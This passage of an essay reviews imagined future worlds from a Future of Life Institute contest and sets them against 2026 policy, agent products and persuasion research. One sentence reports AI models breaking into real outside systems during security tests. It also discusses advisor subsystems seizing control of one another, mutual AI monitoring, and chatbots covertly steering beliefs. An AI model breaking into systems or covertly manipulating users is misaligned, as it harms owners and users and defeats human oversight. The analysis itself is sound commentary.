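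Less than a year after FLI announced the contest winners, the Pacific state of Tuvalu said it planned to become the first digital nation. It had already made a digital copy of the first part of its land it expects to lose. The team learned of this from Riesen, according to the Future of Life Institute interview. He described a video in which a man gives a speech on a beach as water rises around him, and the viewer gradually realises that the whole landscape is digital. Tracey Kamande found it sad that their fiction was coming true so fast.

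So far it has come true only in part. Tuvalu still had land when it made its announcement, so nobody yet knew whether other countries would treat a state as an equal after its territory was gone.

Digital citizens would also still need a physical place to live. Conrad Whitaker said that governments, like some gangs, hold a monopoly on violence and provide services such as firefighting. An online nation cannot easily do either, so its citizens would depend on a government with land, which could refuse to let them stay. Being free to change digital nations would be less useful to people with no right to live anywhere.

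### Who gets a say?

"AI for the People" keeps territorial states but changes who makes the laws. The United States and Britain adopt sortition, choosing lawmakers by lot, as courts choose juries and ancient Athens filled many public offices. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Chi Rainer Bornfree argued that a random panel represents the population better than elected politicians do, partly because it includes people who would never seek office. People who lose their jobs to AI would also have more time for politics.

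Riesen asked whether experts should decide specialised questions instead. Bornfree traced this objection to Plato, who wanted shipbuilders to build the ships. He answered that there may be one best way to build a ship but there is no single best answer in politics, and that people learn to handle political conflict by taking part in it. Panels would also hear from experts before deciding. This is a good defence for questions about what a society should value. But whether a particular AI system is safe to release is closer to a question about shipbuilding, and a panel of beginners would depend heavily on whoever selected its evidence. Riesen suggested that AI could help with that, and Bornfree replied that it would first have to make up fewer facts.

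Athens let only some residents take part, and Riesen wondered who would be eligible in this world, and whether the lottery would include animals, since they are recognised as intelligent there. Bornfree had not considered this, and decided that animals should give testimony while humans make the laws, but worried that this might still be too human-centred.

The testimony would come through brain implants. A person hears a dog bark, blinks to select translation and hears English. Bornfree got the idea from research that used AI to interpret pigs' calls, and was unsure whether humans could reply. If they could not, nobody could question an animal witness or check the translation, so the company that built the translator would in effect speak for the chimpanzees.

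"Crossing Points" is more concerned with people designers overlook. In one of its stories, an Indonesian grandfather complains that his advanced medical AI doesn't understand his dialect. Developers who test a product only on people like themselves would never discover this problem. As a real example of what designers can learn from users, Elaine Czech told Riesen that players with impaired vision find their way in *The Legend of Zelda* by swinging the hero's sword like a cane. She and Vanessa Hanschke want developers to involve overlooked users from the start and pay them properly for their time.

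The team applies this argument to the enemies of technology in its world, a sometimes violent group of "heavily unplugged men". In the Future of Life Institute interview, Riesen asked whether the AI systems try to de-radicalise them. Czech replied that radical groups show where society is failing people, even when their own plans are terrible. Their complaints could reveal harms that designers missed, but someone must still have the power to act on them. In this world, AGIs are rare and expensive, a United Nations consortium regulates them, and governments and companies are their main users, so the grandfather can report a problem but can't make anyone fix it.

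Countries also fight over who controls these systems. One AGI places stockpiles and trade routes to reduce international tension, then expects countries to compete for control of it, so it creates a virtual war in which they can win shares of control over its updates. Riesen compared this to the board game Risk. The virtual war would keep the peace only if a losing country with a real army accepted the result.

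### The global alliance in "To Light"

Mako Yass's alliance, the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence, forms after demoncatting gives governments public evidence of danger. Fear makes them willing to cooperate, and virtual reality makes cooperation easier. By 2037 the average user spends almost 90% of waking hours in virtual reality, using headsets the size of ordinary glasses. People can meet someone from another organisation as easily as a colleague. Yass told Riesen that organisations might then struggle to stay separate and an arms race might become impossible.

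Riesen liked the idea, but said in the Future of Life Institute interview that cooperation on this scale would be very difficult today, even with such a strong fear behind it. Yass had just said that the world probably couldn't build the alliance yet. He had written most of his story to work out what would need to change. Before the contest he had seen no solution to the rivalry between countries and could only hope that companies would do the right thing. Now he had one possible solution, though he said there was "no guarantee that that solution will work".

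His use of virtual reality is the weaker half of the plan, because distance is not the main obstacle to cooperation between rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic compete even though both have their headquarters in San Francisco. Yass seemed aware of this, as he wanted more stories about the conflicts that prevent openness between countries and did not trust diplomats to describe them honestly.

### What governments and laboratories did in 2026

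A mild version of Yass's scare has since happened. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. This is far less frightening than a forecast of human extinction, but as in "To Light", the evidence was public and came from the developer itself. No global alliance followed, though Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

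More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This supports Yass's belief that researchers would speak up about danger. Governments would still have to agree on when to use such tools.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China and the European Union, so the right powers would be involved. The proposal is much weaker than Wagner's Delhi Accords, which merge rival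 projects and restrict chips. It also conflicts with "Core Central", because Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always stay in control.

The imagined worlds address some real obstacles, including slow governments, a lack of public alarm and decisions that leave most people out, but they deal much less with mistrust. The contest rules guaranteed peace, which real governments can't count on, so a scare in these worlds could lead to cooperation but never to an attack. In September 2026, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" copying of American models by training on their outputs. A merger like the one in the Delhi Accords would require the United States to share the technology it accuses Chinese companies of taking. Each side would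 also need to know that the other had no secret project. Wagner's control of the chip supply would help with that, but the rivals would have to agree to it first.

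## What happens to choice, truth and money when everyone has AI?

"Computing Counsel" is about the AI that people would deal with every day. Everyone in this world eventually has AI advisors, personal systems that gather and filter information and recommend choices. Their forerunners are filters that people use to fight advertising.

### How the advisors end advertising

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Mark L and Riesen worked through the example of buying a pair of trousers. The buyer's AI asks other people's AIs how similar purchases turned out, and they reply with anonymous records. The buyer's AI then performs a Bayesian update, revising its estimate according to how strongly the new evidence favours one answer over another. Suppose it starts with even odds that the buyer will like the trousers. If a similar customer is three times as likely to give a good report when the trousers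 suit such people as when they don't, one good report raises the odds to three to one, or 75%. An advertisement barely changes the odds, because a company praises its good and bad trousers alike.

The AI screens out advertisements, so websites can no longer make money by selling ad space. Riesen said the filter becomes an honest advertising system, and Mark L called it "supercharged word of mouth". He granted that advertising has one proper use, telling people that a product exists, but an AI that searches on its owner's behalf would do that too. He didn't discuss fraud, though companies would have a strong motive to plant fake reports, and anonymity would make them harder to trace.

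OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 to compete with Meta's Muse (Fried 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). They can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Bonifacic 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). So the shopping half of Mark L's idea has arrived about two decades early. It may not end advertising, because Meta earns nearly all its money from advertisements and an agent that ignored them would hurt Meta's business. The legal duty of loyalty that came out of FLI's 2019 summit would address that conflict more directly than a better filter.

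### Who checks a page that only one person reads?

Once the advertising-funded web is gone, people stop visiting websites. They tell an advisor what they want to learn, and it gathers the information and writes a page on the spot. It might rewrite a Wikipedia article so that the facts a reader wants come first, in terms they find easy to understand.

Riesen had noticed that ChatGPT wrote fluently but got details wrong. He asked how anyone would catch such errors if people had no common page to compare against. Mark L admitted that his team had not tried to solve this. He said that ideally parts of the system would have competing incentives, so that one part would be rewarded for exposing another's mistakes. This reminded Riesen of the volunteers who check facts on Wikipedia, and Mark L imagined pairing a sceptical subsystem with an enthusiastic one.

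The Wikipedia comparison is too favorable to the advisors, because all of Wikipedia's readers see the same article and one person's correction helps everyone. A mistake on a page made for one reader disappears with the page. Mark L also didn't say who would pay people to find the facts now that advertising no longer does.

The sceptic and the enthusiast are a small example of what Mark L calls a "parliament". Each advisor consists of several subsystems, none of them conscious, that compete for control of its attention and check one another's work. He said the arrangement was more biological than governmental. It was inspired partly by bird brains, which he described as small clusters of cells that each handle different activities, and partly by *Crystal Society*, a Max Harms novel in which several conscious minds struggle to control one AI.

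The plot of that novel depends on which mind will win, so Riesen asked what stops one subsystem from taking over an advisor. Mark L suggested that a subsystem could tire after making decisions, as he thinks a region of the brain does. His subsystems also run on chips that cannot rewrite themselves and are hard to copy, so none can multiply and delete the others. But he called this "sort of a hand wave", and had no good answer for how to stop a subsystem that became slightly cleverer than the rest and changed their goals to match its own.

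Riesen pointed out that a perfectly balanced parliament might still want something harmful as a whole. Mark L replied that each person has several advisors, which watch one another and punish any that grabs resources it doesn't need. An advisor that expects this will behave from the start, and may even replace a subsystem that misleads it. This could work against a single misbehaving advisor. It would do much less if all of a person's advisors had the same fault, perhaps because they came from the same manufacturer, since none of them would notice anything odd.

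### Garlic, and becoming alike

The pool of shared experience includes information about people as well as trousers. Riesen asked about a line in the entry suggesting that someone's lunch could affect who wants to spend time with them. Mark L imagined a person who eats garlic before a job interview. Other people's AIs learn of it, and each estimates, say, a 1% chance of an unpleasant meeting. Each AI's user loses almost nothing by avoiding the person, so the AI recommends it. When all the AIs do this at once, the person has no company that afternoon and never learns why.

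Riesen called this a subtle and insidious form of discrimination. Mark L agreed, and added that the person's own advisor might recommend giving up garlic, which would make people more alike. But he thought separate advisors would still be fairer than a social credit system that gives each citizen a single score. The advisors could consider someone's whole personality, or find the garlic eater a friend with no sense of smell. This assumes that they try as hard to find good matches as they do to avoid small risks. In the garlic example, each AI behaves sensibly and the harm comes only from their combined advice, so the victim has nobody to complain to, whereas a person with a bad official score can at least dispute it.

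The pressure to conform is stronger because people in this world can alter their own desires with a "neurochemical reset". Riesen worried that lonely people would edit themselves to fit in, until everyone loved the sitcom *Cheers* and every television showed it. Mark L thought the risk was real and cited the blogger Scott Alexander's idea of a universal culture, in which whatever works best everywhere displaces local habits, as Coca-Cola displaces yak's milk. A job applicant might even alter their own mind to suit a vacancy.

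On the other hand, the advisors in his story know that varied perspectives are useful, so they deliberately differ from one another and guide people towards unusual hobbies. Mark L could not say which effect would be stronger. Riesen suggested that personalisation might help, since a company could make a million different colas, each perfect for ten people. Mark L replied that someone might drink such a cola all day and neglect food, though he hoped an advisor would have nutrients added to it.

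### Art that people cannot stop watching

"Computing Counsel" describes television that is something like that cola. AI-generated series fit their viewers so closely that some people develop "art paralysis syndrome" and cannot look away. Mark L got the idea from reports of people who played the video game *World of Warcraft* until they died. He had read about these deaths in an essay on superstimuli, which are things that excite an appetite more strongly than anything people evolved with. The Future of Life Institute's notes attribute the essay to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. When Riesen asked what such a series would contain, Mark L could not say, and joked that if he could imagine it, it might distract him.

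A movement called the neo-ascetics resists this art. Its members object to indulgence rather than technology itself. They start by opposing an excess of AI-generated shows and later use the reset, which can also cure art paralysis, to remove their own sex drives. Mark L compared them to people who install ad blockers, using technology to fight technology. Some members of his art club told him nobody would go that far. He replied that people whose sexuality brought them only frustration might well be happier without it.

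Riesen then asked why the neo-ascetics don't remove their wish to be ascetic instead. If people can choose their desires, how should they decide which ones to keep? Mark L said each individual had to decide that and he couldn't answer it. The lack of an answer matters for his whole world, because the advisors are supposed to satisfy their owners' desires, and once desires can change on request, an advisor could do that just as well by persuading its owner to want less.

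### The bubbles in "Hall of Mirrors"

Michael Vassar's world has the same powers of personalisation, but businesses control most of them. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said that children there start exploring the web early, and those with inattentive parents find unlimited attention online. The first commercial and open-source products to reach a child adapt to what holds the child's interest and supply more of it, which shapes what the child looks for next. By adulthood, these feedback loops have drawn almost everyone into a media bubble, where information and company are so tailored that people inside no longer accept the same facts as people outside. Parents with technical skill and firm views can choose their child's bubble, and the child will probably stay in it.

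Vassar expects children to learn at least four or five times faster than they do now, mostly at home, while schools stand empty. But the inhabitants of this world lose any common way of settling a question. Cryptocurrency hides fortunes so well that kidnapping gangs keep some of the best records of who is rich, and start-ups buy these records to find investors.

Riesen asked why AI doesn't help people agree, since in this world it can show groups whether their behaviour serves their goals. Vassar answered that AI is enormously helpful in establishing whatever goals its designers choose, and most designers want people to consume products. In China, which has the largest bubble, values are more widely shared and the power structure is more unified, and the same technology unites people around long lives, a clean environment and stability. Vassar thought developers could already train language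 models to call out nonsense and give social support to people who do the same.

Experiments since then mostly support him. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI. When researchers told it only to offer relevant facts and counterarguments, belief fell by nearly 12 points on average, about as much as when they told it to persuade. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. But Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, they asked almost 4,000 Americans to discuss a theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. A simple instruction to use only accurate information made the models far worse at promoting conspiracies.

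Secretly steering people seems harder than Vassar's talk of near-total "mind control" implies. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, one used an ordinary chatbot, and one used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the one open conversation.

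Open persuasion also fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points right after a conversation to 1.9 points when researchers contacted the same people again that September. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside studies.

These results are evidence against the idea that chatbots quietly change their users' beliefs. They are weaker evidence against the influence of a bubble, because an eight-week experiment can't reproduce one that starts in childhood, selects most of what a person sees and can renew a fading effect every day.

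### Why the offices stay open

In "Hall of Mirrors", AI could in theory replace every white-collar worker, but people stay employed for political and personal reasons. When Riesen asked what they do all day, Vassar said that in most organisations they would practise "pure office politics" and then recover with AI therapists. He guessed the therapists would be good enough to cut deaths from overdoses and similar causes to a third or a quarter of the present rate. The jobs survive because they give people a way to claim money. A few companies and their essential workers supply food and goods, and most other economic activity is a struggle over who gets the wealth.

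Vassar nonetheless told Riesen that this was fairly close to a best case, comparing it with collapse or extinction. In his world energy is almost free, travel is cheap and medicine is much better. He also thought its people would find the present far more frightening than people today would find 2045, which would seem mainly addictive to today's people. He argued that even whoever runs an exploitative bubble has reasons to keep its inhabitants sane enough to go on receiving government benefits. That protection is weak because it lasts only while the inhabitants are valuable as customers.

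Recent hiring figures match the offices he describes in one respect. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The gap comes from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while the share barely changed in the economy as a whole.

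The researchers warn that AI may not explain the whole gap, since interest rates rose and companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. If AI is part of the cause, office politics may be protecting people who already have jobs and hurting those looking for their first. Vassar's story includes little about how anyone would get a job in his offices.

### Could greed produce a basic income?

If most people no longer earn wages, they need another source of income. Several of the contest's worlds use universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions. In "Computing Counsel", inequality becomes so severe that the poor have nothing left to spend, so corporations lobby for a UBI, hoping to earn back more than they contribute.

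Mark L's example was a corporation that makes up 20% of the economy and expects to receive 40% of what people spend from their UBI. Suppose the government raises 100 from companies in proportion to their size, and people spend all of it. The corporation pays 20 and takes in 40. With two invented rivals, the accounts might look like this:

| Corporation | Pays | Takes in | Difference before costs |
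|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| B | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| C | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The differences always add up to zero, because the money taken in is the same money that the companies paid, so A can gain only what B and C lose. A also has to cover its production costs. If goods that sell for 40 cost 25 to produce, A makes 15 on them, but it paid 20 into the scheme, so it loses 5 overall. To come out ahead, it needs to keep more than half of the extra sales as profit, which a software company might manage but a grocer would not.

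Enough corporations could still support the plan if each overestimated its own share. If all three expect to take in 60, they will all lobby for the UBI, although their expectations add up to 180. Mark L's story depends on this kind of mistake, because his corporations forget that newcomers will compete for the money too.

Riesen asked what would happen if a few corporations dominated instead. Mark L conceded that a single dominant corporation would end any chance of a UBI. If it paid in 100, it could never get back more than 100, so it would have no reason to lobby for one. The plan requires competing corporations as well as new companies.

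Without the advisors' honest product information, the largest companies could recapture the UBI payments through marketing. The advisors would tell neighbours about someone who sews excellent trousers at home but has no advertising budget, and that business could grow until it took customers from the big firms. Even then, corporations that were losing money every year would presumably lobby to abolish the UBI, and its survival would depend on voters.

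### Shares, data and debt

In "To Light", Mako Yass instead starts over by giving every person an equal share of all the resources that humanity will ever have. When Riesen asked in the Future of Life Institute interview how this equality would last, Yass said the world would probably stay fair if everyone also had the best possible financial advice, though he was unsure whether it would need further redistribution. It probably would, because equally well-advised people can still have different luck, and early differences have a very long time to grow in a world where people may live indefinitely. Children born after the shares are handed out would also need shares, which would have to come from somewhere.

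In "AI for the People", people earn part of their living by selling their personal data. Anonymous hackers build a social network called Our Time that encourages empathy, and its users can sell the information they generate there. Chi Rainer Bornfree told Riesen that this gives people control of their data and an income when AI does many jobs. Riesen asked what sort of people would sell, and under what pressure. Bornfree replied that people already give their data away, and that medical researchers as well as advertisers would want it.

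The Future of Life Institute interview calls this income a form of UBI, but people have to give up their privacy to receive it. Riesen also doubted that a slower, kinder network could keep its audience. When he asked how the company would make money, Bornfree said, "I'm not sure." The plan would work especially badly alongside Mark L's, because advisors that made advertising useless would drive away many of the buyers.

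In "Hall of Mirrors", a large majority of people have debts greater than their assets, and the authorities keep giving them credit as a matter of policy. Vassar linked this to seigniorage, the profit from issuing money that costs less to make than it is worth. Governments usually keep that profit, but in his world it spreads through the population. He said that capitalist societies have always struggled to stop everyone from fighting for control of the money supply, and that many have collapsed over it. His imagined society survives because automation has made it rich enough to afford the waste. Its people have lost track of wealth, and many care more about having a large and happy family.

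Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, rejects the premise that all these schemes share. Irwin and Brown reported that he wants governments to put full employment ahead of cash payments for lost work, and to use the gains from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He reasons that workers with several offers have the bargaining power to demand better pay and conditions. The schemes would give people very different amounts of that power. Yass's citizens own property, and Bornfree's can at least refuse to sell their data, though one person's refusal would have little effect. Vassar's debtors have nothing to withhold and would have little defence if the credit stopped.
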